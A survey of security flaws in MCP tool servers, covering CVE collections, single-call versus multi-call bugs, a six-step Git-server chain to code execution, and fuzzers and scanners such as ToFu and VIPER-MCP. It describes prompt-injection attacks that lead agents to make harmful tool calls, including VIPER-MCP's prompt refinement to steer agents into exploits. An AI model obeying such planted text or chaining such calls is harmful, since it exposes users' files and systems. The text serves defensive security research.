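In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and got 116 entries, of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. They also searched the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers for problem reports containing words such as "security" or "vulnerability". They found 147 reports, of which 18 described further valid vulnerabilities.

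He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, used only CVE records, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of reported vulnerabilities. Their search returned 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. They removed 11 that were duplicates, rejected records or empty placeholders, then 72 that didn't clearly refer to the protocol, since "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging and industrial control. They also removed eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed. That left 24 vulnerabilities, with 11 in servers, eight in client applications and five in development kits.

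| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 7 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 9 | 5 |
| Other ways of running an attacker's code | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 2 |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 0 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 53 | 24 |

Most of these flaws let hostile input reach a sink, such as a command line or a file operation. Shi and colleagues put 43 of their 53 flaws in this group, and He and colleagues attribute 18 of their 24 to poor input validation. One call is usually enough to trigger such a flaw, because the tool immediately uses the hostile string it receives as an argument. But the type of flaw doesn't determine the number of calls. Command injection would take two calls if `create_note` stored a hostile title and `export_note`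 later put that title into a command.

Shi and colleagues recorded when each flaw takes effect. 40 flaws do so when an application calls a tool, and 13 during registration, when the application connects and reads the list of tools. These groups don't show how many calls a flaw needs, because one that needs five tool calls belongs in the same group as one that needs a single call. The labels that He and colleagues gave each record, for type, component and root cause, don't give the number of calls either. Researchers could work out this number without new tests by reading reports and patches, as Yuan and colleagues did with events in distributed systems.

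The percentages in both collections are rough. The two teams started with 116 and 119 records from much the same period, yet one kept 35 server flaws and the other 11. Incomplete records explain at most four of the 24-flaw difference, so most of it probably comes from how strictly each team defined a flaw in an MCP server.

### One call to the wrong address

In 2026, several organisations fixed the same flaw, a plain single-call bug. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all had server-side request forgery in their MCP servers. In this type of flaw, a tool contacts a web address supplied by the caller without checking where it leads, so an attacker can use the tool to reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders.

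JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documentation. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address. A tester could have found the problem by calling each tool once with an unapproved address, regardless of any earlier calls.

Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and protection against DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, an attacker makes a domain name point to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. Such an attack has several steps but may involve only one tool call.

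Single-call flaws can be hard to fix properly. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, had a request-forgery flaw too. Its developer blocked private addresses, but a user then pointed out that the new check was too weak. In the collection by Shi and colleagues, four of the 41 flaws with a known repair were still exploitable after the repair.

### The Git server and the filesystem server

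Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, maintains a server that lets agents use Git, a program that tracks changes to the files in a folder (a "repository"). In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the security company Cyata describes three flaws it found in this server.

| Flaw | What one call could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` could turn any folder into a repository | Anthropic removed the tool |
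| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` could overwrite a file outside the repository | The server checks the arguments |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Tools could work on repositories other than the permitted one | The server checks the path |

The `git_diff` flaw is a single-call bug because the tool passed an argument to Git without checking it. The missing path check is also a single-call bug if the computer contains a second repository. According to GitLab, the corrected server follows any links in the path before deciding whether the folder is allowed.

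A single call to the flawed `git_init` tool breaks the server's limits but does little direct harm, since creating a repository leaves the folder's existing files unchanged. The danger comes from later calls. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains that the other tools required an existing repository, and that `git_init` made any accessible folder eligible for them. Because the path check was also missing, an attacker could then use those tools to read private files into the model's context. Cyata also found a series of six ordinary Git calls that removes a file from such a folder.

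To run their own code, attackers also needed a way to write files. Anthropic's separate filesystem server provides one, as do some code editors with built-in agents. In Cyata's six-step attack, the Git server created a repository, the next four steps wrote files, including the repository's settings, and a final Git call applied those settings and ran the attacker's code. The filesystem server worked as intended. Fuzzing each server separately would probably not have found this attack, however many calls each test contained.

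The number of calls needed to find the problem depends on the oracle. An oracle that reports any change outside the permitted folder catches `git_init` after one call, while one that reports only a missing file or a running command needs six. By the definition in the first section, creating the forbidden repository is a single-call bug and the code execution is sequence-dependent, but removing `git_init` stops both.

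Cyata assumes the attacker plants text which the agent reads and obeys, so a longer attack gives the model more chances to refuse. Shi and colleagues wrote 792 attack prompts for known vulnerable tools and found that 57% of attempts succeeded against GPT-4o with no added defence. Newer models may refuse more often. The success rate for a series of six calls could be much lower, but it could also be fairly high, because creating a repository or adding a file to it looks harmless.

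The disclosure history suggests that researchers have a reason to look for long attacks. Cyata reported the missing path check and the `git_init` problem in June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day. The team then looked for more direct impact, and in July it reported the `git_diff` flaw, a new single-call bug, along with a six-step attack that led to code execution. Anthropic then reopened the case, but it's hard to know which of the two findings led it to do so.

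He et al. list the three Git flaws as separate entries and label `git_init` as path traversal. The six-step combination has no entry of its own.

### A reply that goes to the wrong application

CVE-2026-25536, in the official TypeScript development kit, is the clearest case of a flaw that one call can't trigger. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), describes two related mistakes.

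The first involves the transport, the part of the kit that carries messages between an application and the server. The transport keeps a table of which connection is waiting for the answer to each request number. If a developer uses one transport for several applications, two requests can have the same number:

| Step | Event | Connection listed for request 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application A sends its request 5, a slow search | A |
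| 2 | Application B sends its own request 5 | B |
| 3 | The server finishes A's search | B, which receives A's results |

Matching numbers are likely because the kit's standard client counts up from 0, but they are harmless when each application has its own transport. The leak also requires the two requests to overlap in time, and an installation with only one client is safe.

A single tool call could not reveal any part of this bug. Even a fuzzer that tries long sequences would miss the leak if it used one client and waited for each reply, as RESTler's basic search does. The first section's definition of a sequence-dependent bug assumes that each call finishes before the next begins. To cover this case, the definition has to count a call that is still running as part of the server's state.

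The second mistake is to connect one server object to several applications. The object stores only the newest connection, so a progress update or a question to the user can go to the wrong application. Some of these leaks happen only if request numbers also match, but a notification the server sends outside any request always goes to the application that connected last.

According to the advisory, both mistakes are most common in stateless deployments, while servers that create separate objects for each session are safe. Removing sessions from the protocol therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of leak. The newer kit prevents it by creating a fresh server object for each request.

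Version 1.26.0 of the kit fixed the flaw by raising an error when a developer reuses either object unsafely. This also makes the mistake much easier to test for, because in stateless mode a second request through the same transport now fails immediately. Two calls in a row are enough to reveal it, and they don't have to overlap.

The advisory came out on February 4, 2026, within the period that He and colleagues searched, but their list of 24 doesn't include this flaw.

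### Langflow's combined flaws

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents, and it can offer users' workflows as MCP tools. IBM handles its vulnerability reports. In July, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) described CVE-2026-9198, an attack that combines two flaws. The attacker first obtained an administrator's token from the automatic login feature, which gave one to anyone who asked. The attacker then used it to submit code to a feature meant to check the code, but the server ran it. IBM fixed this in version 1.10.1.

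Each of the two flaws was a bug on its own, with its own CVE number. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) gives the login flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, and Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) gives the code flaw 9.9. IBM scored the combination at 9.8. The login flaw let people without an account reach the code flaw, but a tester with an account could have found either flaw with one request. Both requests also went to Langflow's ordinary web interface, so this isn't really a sequence of tool calls.

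Another problem with counting from CVE records is that a combination of faults doesn't always get its own record. Langflow's two faults have three records, including one for the combination. The Git server's three faults also have three records, but none is for the combination, so a count of multi-step attacks by CVE number would include the one in Langflow and miss the one in the Git server.

The October bulletin is harder to interpret. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists four flaws, two of which require no account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. IBM's summary refers to code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration means asking the server to list its tools.

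Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, interprets these two flaws as a chain in which the attacker gets an administrator's session through automatic login, lists the tools, creates a workflow containing code and runs it. This is plausible, but IBM's wording, as quoted in The Hacker News, doesn't describe those steps. A public testing module for the authentication flaw starts a session and lists the tools without running any code. The authentication bypass is clearly a bug by itself, but it's uncertain whether the code flaw works without it, so this case is weak evidence for flaws that need several calls.

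The bulletin does show the risk of fixing such a chain only partly. IBM says one of the four flaws comes from an incomplete fix to automatic login. According to Trent, earlier fixes made the tokens expire sooner, but anonymous callers could still get them. Version 1.13.0 fixes all four flaws and turns automatic login off by default.

A less prominent Langflow flaw is probably a better example of a bug that depends on a sequence of calls. IBM describes CVE-2026-12763 as a failure to separate users' entries in a cache, which stores results for reuse. A logged-in attacker could access another user's MCP server context. Since a cache can leak only what an earlier request put there, the flaw almost certainly needs a request from each user, in the right order. IBM scored it at just 4.2 and fixed it in version 1.11.3.

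### Why the record favours single calls

Among these cases, the leak in the TypeScript kit definitely needs more than one call, and the Langflow cache flaw very probably does. Two is a small number compared with the dozens of injection and path-traversal flaws. But the public record contains only what people looked for, recognised and reported, so the small number could mean either that sequence-dependent bugs are rare or that they are just hard to find.

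For example, suppose tool servers contain 100 single-call bugs and 100 sequence-dependent ones. Testers who mostly send single calls might find 50 of the single-call bugs and, by chance, two of the others. If there were still 100 single-call bugs but only four sequence-dependent ones, and testers found half of each kind, the record would again list 50 and two, so readers couldn't tell from the counts alone which situation produced them.

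Testers probably do look mainly for single-call flaws. One independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported all five request-forgery flaws that Stanciuc describes. Mohiuddin had argued in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, and the reports support that argument. But they also show how much one person's interests can affect a small record. Five reports of leaks between users would have made such leaks look just as typical.

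Security companies' guidance has a similar focus. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* introduces its research by claiming that "Every MCP attack is hostile text hiding in an ordinary-looking payload". Its four examples cover instructions hidden in tool descriptions, theft of conversation histories, invisible terminal text and badly stored credentials. None involves calls that are harmless on their own but unsafe in a certain order.

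Automated testers have similar limits. ToFu fuzzes one tool at a time. RESTler's method of connecting calls requires a description of each tool's results, which Shi and colleagues found for only 234 of the 1,856 tools they examined (13%).

Researchers' search terms may also exclude some sequence-dependent bugs. A user who deletes a note and still finds it in a search might report a faulty index without using the word "security" or "vulnerability", and Shi and colleagues would then miss the report. Leaks that depend on timing may never recur, which makes them hard to confirm. Less severe flaws may also go unreported. He and colleagues found that 21 of their 24 vulnerabilities were rated high or critical. They suggest that this is because MCP servers often have privileged access, but selective reporting could also explain it.

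Some of the bias also favours multi-call flaws. Researchers may build a long attack to prove that a simple mistake matters, as in the Git server case. Published attacks with many steps can therefore make it seem that testers need many steps to find the underlying bug more often than they do.

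## ToFu: coverage-guided fuzzing of one tool at a time

Public reports depend on what people chose to look for, so running the same tests on many servers should give a fairer picture. Ananto and colleagues did this in October 2026 with the fuzzer ToFu, which sends each tool a few thousand separate calls and never plans a series of them. The results therefore show how much a tester can find with single calls, and give some idea of where single calls stop making progress.

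### From a description to a test

ToFu turns limits stated in a tool's description into tests. For example, a tool might be described as reading a "file within the workspace", meaning the folder that the user has opened to the agent. Its schema has two arguments, a string called `path` and a whole number called `max_lines`. The schema accepts any string as the path, so the workspace limit appears only in the description.

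ToFu first collects the tool's name, description and schema. It passes these to a language model, GPT-4.1, along with a list of ToFu's 74 checks, which Ananto and colleagues call sanitizers. Each check covers one kind of mistake, such as opening a file outside the permitted folder, and specifies which arguments it suits, which hostile values to try and what a violation looks like. For the file tool, the model should pick the checks for paths.

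Of the 74 checks, 27 run only if the model picks them. Eleven run on every call, 35 run whenever there is something for them to examine, such as an opened file, and one never runs. The model picked three checks per tool on average and none for 193 tools.

Some checks judge a tool's input. For each of these, the model also writes a rule for what the tool should do when the check objects to an input:

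| Rule | Example | ToFu reports a violation if |
|---|---|---|
| The tool must refuse | a file tool gets a path outside its workspace | the call succeeds |
| The tool may return a harmless substitute | a search tool gets a malformed filter and returns an empty list | the call returns anything else |
| The tool may accept the input | a tool that extracts data from messy text gets messy text | never |

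If the call returns an error, ToFu treats the input as refused, whatever the rule.

In a second request, the model writes about 11 seeds per tool, adapting them from a bank of known hostile values. The file tool's seeds would therefore include paths that lead outside the workspace. The remaining steps use no model. Atheris mutates the seeds using coverage feedback, and the harness decodes the result into arguments that fit the schema. For example, `path` can vary while `max_lines` stays at an ordinary number.

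### Watching the tool or judging its reply

ToFu has two ways to decide that something went wrong, and which one it can use depends mostly on the server's programming language.

ToFu runs Python tools inside its own process and attaches 21 tracers to functions that perform operations such as opening files, starting programs and connecting to the network. After each call to the file tool, the path check follows any links to find the true location of every file the tool opened. It reports a violation if a file lies outside the workspace, even if the path was disguised. The tester has to supply the workspace's location because the description doesn't contain it.

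The idea of watching operations is older than tool servers. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes SystemSan, which detects when an input makes a program run arbitrary commands, whatever language the program is written in. It found such a flaw in a library that reads 3D models. SystemSan looks for behaviour that would be wrong in almost any program, whereas what counts as a violation for ToFu's semantic oracle depends on the tool's purpose. Opening a file in the user's home folder is a violation for the workspace tool but normal for a general file browser.

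JavaScript servers run in a separate process without tracers, so ToFu mostly relies on the rules in the table. If the file tool receives a path that it should refuse and returns normally, ToFu reports a violation without a record of which file the tool opened.

This is weaker evidence. A tool might strip the offending part of the path, read a harmless file inside the workspace and return normally, and ToFu would still report it. Another tool might damage a file and then return an error, which the rule counts as a refusal. In one full run over all the servers, the rule for paths fired on 103 tools, while the check that watches opened files for the same fault fired on six. Most of the path findings therefore needed a person to confirm them.

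The rules can still find serious bugs by themselves. One JavaScript tool takes a web address and returns a screenshot of the page. It checked that the address was well formed but not that it led to a web page, so it would also return screenshots of files and folders on the server's disk. Every such call succeeded. This was a violation only because the tool's description said "webpage", and ToFu used that word to detect it.

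### From 13,875 records to 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues took their servers from MCPCorpus, an existing dataset, and lost most of them along the way.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 13,875 |
| Active GitHub projects with at least ten stars, without clients or duplicates | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one tool recognised in the code | 1,404 |
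| Installs and lists its tools | 482 |
| Runs at least one tool call | 417 |
| At least one call succeeds | 273 |

The early steps mostly narrow the sample to servers that people use. One repository appeared 35 times in the dataset, which would have distorted the results.

The loss from 1,404 to 482 is more worrying, because it depends on how much work goes into installation. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report starting 86% of the local Python servers they tried and 73% of those for Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. ToFu got only 34% of its servers as far as listing their tools. The samples and the definitions of success differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that ToFu could have tested many more servers.

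Even the 273 include servers that ToFu barely tested. Together they have 3,405 tools, and a full run called about 1,500 of them. One of these 273 servers, which is for managing websites, has 123 tools. ToFu called all of them, but only one ever succeeded because the rest failed at login.

### 253 bugs of uneven severity

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. Ananto and colleagues reproduced them by hand and read the code. They also considered what each server was meant to do, to avoid counting intended behavior as a bug, such as a script-running tool running a script. They rejected 103 candidates as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested. The bugs affect 343 tools, since several tools can share the same faulty code.

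A rough guide to severity is MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking of types of flaw.

| Bug | Number | What the tool does | MITRE's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | returns hostile markup from its input unchanged | 1st, if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | reads or writes a file outside its folder | 6th |
| Log injection | 58 | copies line breaks into a log, so that an attacker can fake entries | not listed |
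| Server-side request forgery | 7 | contacts an address it should refuse | 22nd |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | reads a sensitive file and sends it out | not listed |
| Command injection | 3 | lets input change a command that it runs | 9th |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | fails to clean up after a call | not listed |

The condition in the first row matters because reflected output becomes cross-site scripting, which heads MITRE's list, only when a browser renders it. If the text only goes back to the language model, an attacker who wrote the argument gains little by having it repeated. The harm depends on a web page or another tool treating the text as code, which makes it a tool-chain problem in the first section's terms. Log injection similarly does harm only if a person or program trusts the log. Ananto and colleagues consider it low-impact when the log is only debugging output, but they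 don't report how many of the 58 fit that description.

Together, these two types make up 173 of the 253 bugs (68%), so it would be misleading to describe 43% of the servers as seriously vulnerable. But the 64 path-traversal bugs could expose or overwrite private files, and some faults did damage during the tests. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

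The mix of bugs is also very different from the disclosed flaws in the previous section. Command injection accounted for 27 of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected but only three of ToFu's 253. Their collection had no category for reflected output or log injection. People probably report command injection because it is dangerous and don't report a tool that echoes its input. ToFu can also miss command injection in tools that never got past a login, so raw bug counts from a fuzzer and from public records don't measure the same thing.

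### One minute per tool

Fuzzing each tool for 60 seconds, enough time for about 2,600 calls at the median speed, found 231 of the 253 bugs. The other 22 appeared only in longer runs, between 111 seconds and 70 minutes into a tool's fuzzing.

This makes the short runs look slightly better than they were. Only 34 servers also had a 24-hour run, so any bugs in the other 239 that only a longer run would find were missed. In the long runs, 80% of the reproducible bugs appeared within the first minute. If the other servers are similar, one minute per tool missed about a fifth of the reproducible bugs that a day would have found. Ananto and colleagues conclude that time isn't the main limit, which still seems right.

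Code coverage also levelled off early. In the long runs, 73% of tools reached at least 90% of their final coverage within a minute. Of eight tools that Ananto and colleagues plotted separately, five kept gaining coverage after the first minute, but none gained any after about an hour. One of them, which compares players in a fantasy football game, went from 187 covered edges (jumps between pieces of code) to 495.

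Coverage can level off before the fuzzer has run most of the code. On an empty notes server, coverage of `read_note` would level off almost immediately, because every identifier leads to the same "not found" reply. However long the fuzzer ran, it would need to create a note first to reach more code.

ToFu's coverage measurements can also leave out the code that does a tool's work. A browser tool may consist of a few lines that pass instructions to Chromium, the program behind several web browsers. ToFu doesn't measure coverage inside Chromium, so it has little to guide its mutations for such a tool.

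### Which parts of ToFu do the work

To see how much each part contributes, Ananto and colleagues removed parts of ToFu and repeated the one-minute runs on all 273 servers. They didn't verify these results by hand, so the table counts candidates. The complete version found fewer than the earlier total of 508 because that total combined several rounds of testing.

| Version | Candidates | Change | Path traversal only |
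|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, average of three runs | 430 | | 101 |
| Seeds built from the bank without a model | 396 | −8% | 91 |
| Only the 11 checks that always run | 311 | −28% | 0 |
| No model for either purpose | 293 | −32% | 0 |
| No seeds | 244 | −43% | 1 |

Seeds matter most, but most of their benefit comes from having a bank of hostile values at all, and the model's help in writing them matters much less. The model helps more by choosing the checks, since ToFu found no path traversal when the model didn't choose them.

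Running all 74 checks on every tool isn't a good substitute for having the model pick them. It more than doubled the number of reports, and on the tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. It also found 13 real bugs that the normal version missed. Five of those were in one JavaScript server, where the model had picked a check that works only in Python.

The tracers matter mainly for Python. Without them, candidates in the first full run fell from 169 to 107 in Python servers and by one in JavaScript servers.

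None of these versions turns off coverage feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether coverage guidance helped. The version without seeds comes closest to testing this, because it had to build its inputs from nothing, guided by coverage. It found one path-traversal candidate, compared with about 100 for the complete version.

There is a good reason to expect that result. Suppose the file tool never checks whether a path lies inside the workspace. An outside path then runs the same code as an inside one, so it adds no new coverage. The `check` function in the first section gave the fuzzer a branch to discover at every step, but a missing check adds none. Coverage is more likely to help when a tool checks its input incorrectly, or when the hostile value has to pass through several layers of parsing first.

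The 22 late bugs are some evidence that mutation helped. At the median speed, running 11 seeds takes about a quarter of a second, so any bug found after 111 seconds almost certainly came from a changed input. But random changes to the same seeds might have found those bugs too. A fair comparison would run ToFu without coverage feedback, using the same seeds, mutations and time, much as Meng and colleagues switched off AFLNet's state feedback. Until someone runs that comparison, ToFu's results are good evidence for hostile seeds and semantic oracles, but little evidence about whether coverage guidance helps.

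The results also vary by chance between runs. The three complete runs found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 were common to all three. If a sequence tester finds a bug that one single-call run missed, another single-call run might have found it too.

### Comparison with a language model's code review

Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five other ways of testing servers, including the method from *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The most interesting comparison is with a plain language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which they asked to review each tool once, with access to web search, and give a verdict.

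The model flagged 119 servers and ToFu flagged 118, with 71 in common. ToFu alone flagged 47, and the model alone flagged 48. If the two had flagged servers independently, both would have flagged about 51 of the same servers (118 × 119 ÷ 273), so their agreement is only moderately better than chance. Even when both flagged a server, they may have flagged it for different bugs.

ToFu's count is more reliable than Sonnet 5's because people verified the bugs ToFu found but not those the model reported. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Hunt Them All* that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI identified in MCP server repositories were exploitable. Their review covered more than 19,000 repositories and may have used a quite different method, so that rate can't simply be applied to Sonnet 5. But it is a reason not to assume that all 48 extra servers have real bugs.

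Some of them probably do. In the website server where nearly every call failed at login, the model flagged seven tools. Four put an identifier into a web address without escaping it, and two made the server fetch an address supplied by the caller. ToFu couldn't confirm or rule out these problems without a working account, whereas a reviewer needs only the code. The model also wrongly passed a server for running commands, in which ToFu found a command injection.

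Using both makes sense because the model can read code that the fuzzer can't reach, and the fuzzer can demonstrate a fault that the model overlooked. A code reviewer could in principle also notice that one tool stores a value which another uses unsafely, but this comparison used a separate verdict on each tool, which isn't a good way to find such interactions.

### Tools whose code never ran

The five other methods together flagged 88 servers in which ToFu found nothing. In about 55 of these (63%), ToFu never reached the tool's main code. These servers failed to start, hung at start-up, or rejected every input because of its format or a missing credential.

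For the question of call sequences, it matters a lot which of these happened. Ananto and colleagues give only the combined figure, but the obstacles need different remedies:

| Obstacle | Remedy | Could an earlier tool call help? |
|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't start | install missing parts or fix the configuration | no |
| The tool needs an account or another running service | supply credentials or set up the service | rarely |
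| The tool accepts only a particular file format | build a valid file as a seed | rarely |
| The tool needs the identifier of an existing item | create the item and reuse its identifier | yes |

The first two have nothing to do with combinations of calls. The website server, for example, rejected single calls and would have rejected a series of calls too. Some servers do have a login tool, but calling it achieves nothing without a valid account.

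A sequence fuzzer by itself could fix only the problem in the last row. Ananto and colleagues expect that seeds with the required identifiers would recover part of the gap, so this problem accounts for some of the 55, though possibly a small share. That share could grow as testers remove the other obstacles. For example, once somebody supplies an account for a project-management server, its tools will probably need a project identifier next.

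Even then, many bugs in such tools might take only one call to trigger once the item exists, like most of the GitLab bugs that RESTler's developers described.

The 63% also leaves out servers that no other method flagged, and the other methods miss problems too. In the servers that ToFu did reach, a tool like `read_note` may have returned "not found" for every call without any other method flagging it.

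### State left over between calls

ToFu plans single calls, but each one may not start from a fresh state. Ananto and colleagues describe no reset between executions. As with other Atheris harnesses, data in a Python tool's memory can survive from one call to the next. LLVM recommends that code under test not modify global state, though not as a strict rule, and tool servers weren't written with that advice in mind.

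JavaScript servers run separately and could in theory restart for each call, but this is unlikely. At 43 calls per second, each call has about 23 milliseconds, which is hardly enough to start Node and load a server. Files probably persist between calls too. ToFu's sandbox keeps parallel runs separate by giving each fuzzer a private temporary folder, but all of a fuzzer's calls share that folder.

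So ToFu may have run many accidental sequences, mostly repeated calls to the same tool. Two exports under the same name could expose the overwriting bug in `export_note`, if a note already existed. An accidental sequence of create, delete and search is much less likely, because ToFu fuzzes one tool at a time.

ToFu would also have trouble recognising a bug that depends on earlier calls. It records only the call that triggered the violation, so a reviewer who replayed that call on a fresh server might reject the candidate. Some of the 103 rejected candidates could be such bugs, although false alarms are a simpler explanation for most of them.

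The same reasoning suggests that nearly all of the 253 verified bugs are single-call bugs. People reproduced them, and in most of the types listed, a malicious argument causes harm during the call that contains it. Replaying each bug on a fresh server would show whether a single call is enough to trigger it.

One of the 74 checks looks for leftover state by searching a tool's output for data from an earlier session. It found none in the first full run. This is weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because the check works only in Python and the leak in the TypeScript kit required two applications to have requests in progress at once.

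### Why sequences remain future work

Ananto and colleagues suggest extending ToFu to sequences of calls by linking the outputs of some tools to the arguments of others, then mutating both the arguments and the order of calls. They leave this to future work because choosing useful sequences from a large collection of tools is an open problem.

On the server with 123 tools, fuzzing every ordered pair of tools for one minute each would take ten and a half days, compared with about two hours for fuzzing each tool separately. Testing only pairs of linked tools would take less time, but Shi and colleagues found that few tools describe their results well enough for a program to find the links.

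Some testers choose the sequence of calls themselves instead of searching for it. Huang and colleagues built MCP-FSD, which tests whether tools disclose files outside their proper scope. In Anthropic's Git server, they found that `git_add` could stage a file from outside the repository, marking it for the next saved version. A later call to `git_diff_staged` returned the file's contents. MCP-FSD resets the server's state and replays both calls in that order. It counts a disclosure only if the contents appear in a reply, so it needs the second call.

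ToFu might have caught the same fault with a single call to `git_add`, which accepts a path that it should reject. But ToFu couldn't have shown that the file's contents leak, and fuzzing `git_diff_staged` alone would reveal nothing because its arguments are harmless. As with `git_init` in the previous section, a strict oracle can make some of the calls in a sequence unnecessary for detecting a fault.

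Ananto and colleagues propose applying the existing checks at every call in a sequence, which would work better for some checks than for others. Suppose `create_note` stores a hostile title and `export_note` later puts it into a command. In a Python server, the tracers could still catch this because they monitor the command that runs. The rules that check input would miss it at the second call, where the only argument is an ordinary identifier. None of the 74 checks tracks what earlier calls deleted, so a fuzzer that created a note, deleted it and then found it in a search would report nothing.

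## VIPER-MCP and the scanners: what other tests find call by call

Most other public tests of tool servers also look for flaws that a single call can trigger. They differ in how they choose that call and in how much evidence they require before reporting a flaw. VIPER-MCP, from May 2026, requires the most evidence, because an AI agent has to make the dangerous call itself before a flaw is reported.

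### Following an argument to a sink

VIPER-MCP starts with a server's source code. Sun and colleagues use CodeQL, a tool for searching code, to trace each tool argument through the program and check whether its value can reach a sink. The search covers command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal flaws. If the value passes through a suitable safeguard, such as a function that neutralises special characters in a command, VIPER-MCP drops the path. A second search identifies the tool each remaining path belongs to.

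VIPER-MCP then tries the paths on a running server, where hooks on the sinks record what reaches them. It prompts an agent and revises the prompt over several rounds, keeping the versions that bring the agent closer to the right tool and the hostile value closer to the sink.

It therefore uses progress towards a sink as feedback, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer would use newly executed code. This suits missing-check flaws. Triggering one often adds no new coverage, as with the file tool in the previous section, but a hook on the sink can still detect it.

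There is also direct evidence that this feedback helps, whereas ToFu's experiments provide none for code coverage. The full version triggered a flaw in 120 of 130 servers with known flaws. With the same budget, a version that randomly chose which prompt to develop further triggered flaws in 77. Language models' output varies from run to run, but the 43-server gap is probably too large to be chance.

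### Several steps inside one call

Sun and colleagues write that some flaws have "multi-step taint paths", where the steps are operations inside one tool's code. One of their examples is `lanhu_say`, a tool for managing project messages, which takes a web address as an argument. In a single call, the code extracts a project number from the address, inserts it into a file path and opens the file. It doesn't check that the extracted value is a number, so a hostile value can lead to a file elsewhere on the disk.

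VIPER-MCP would probably miss a flaw that is split between two tools, such as when `create_note` stores a hostile title and `export_note` later puts it into a command. The code search treats only tool arguments as hostile. When `export_note` reads the title from disk, the title is no longer an argument, so the search would normally stop tracking it.

The agent would have little trouble with such a case, because it can call several tools in response to one prompt and copy identifiers from one reply into the next call. But VIPER-MCP sends the agent only towards paths that the code search has already found. Some of the confirmed attacks may include a preparatory call, such as creating a file to work on, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many calls each attack took.

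### 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers so far. False alarms should be rare because, in each case, the agent called the intended tool, the hostile value reached the sink and the call had a visible effect.

That is about one flaw per 376 repositories. ToFu found 74 bugs of the same three classes in 273 servers, or about one for every four servers. The servers can't differ enough in quality to explain that gap. For ToFu, Ananto and colleagues counted only servers they had already got working, whereas for VIPER-MCP, Sun and colleagues counted every repository they scanned and don't report how many of the servers started. VIPER-MCP also had to get hostile values past an agent, which often rewrote them into harmless ones before making the call.

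Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two scanners. *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) introduced the first, McpSafetyScanner, in which several AI agents probe a server and write a report. The second, Cisco's MCP Scanner, judges a server mainly by its tool descriptions. Sun and colleagues ran all three on the 130 flawed servers and on 130 others in which two experts had found no such flaw.

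| Tester | Flawed servers flagged | Clean servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92%) | 0 |
| McpSafetyScanner | 47 (36%) | 56 (43%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 (27%) | 32 (25%) |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it discovered 67 of the flawed servers itself. Its ten misses involved types of flaw that it doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so they must all be among the other 63 servers. It found flaws in 84% of those, which is still a good result.

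McpSafetyScanner flagged a larger share of the clean servers than of the flawed ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged nearly equal shares of both, so their verdicts on these types of flaw were no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues explain that McpSafetyScanner often treated an ordinary ability, such as reading files, as evidence of a security problem, and that Cisco's scanner can't trace what happens to an argument inside the code.

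VIPER-MCP's own weakness is that it depends heavily on the language model behind it. In a separate experiment with five cheaper models, changing the model that wrote and judged the prompts had a very large effect, while changing the model for the agent under attack made little difference. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and judging the prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so in at most two, because the model refused to help. Somebody who repeats the study with a more cautious model could wrongly conclude that the servers are safe.

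It is also slow, taking about 15 minutes per server on average, nearly all of it spent running the agent and revising prompts. At that rate, scanning 39,884 servers one after another would take more than a year.

### Testing servers on the open internet

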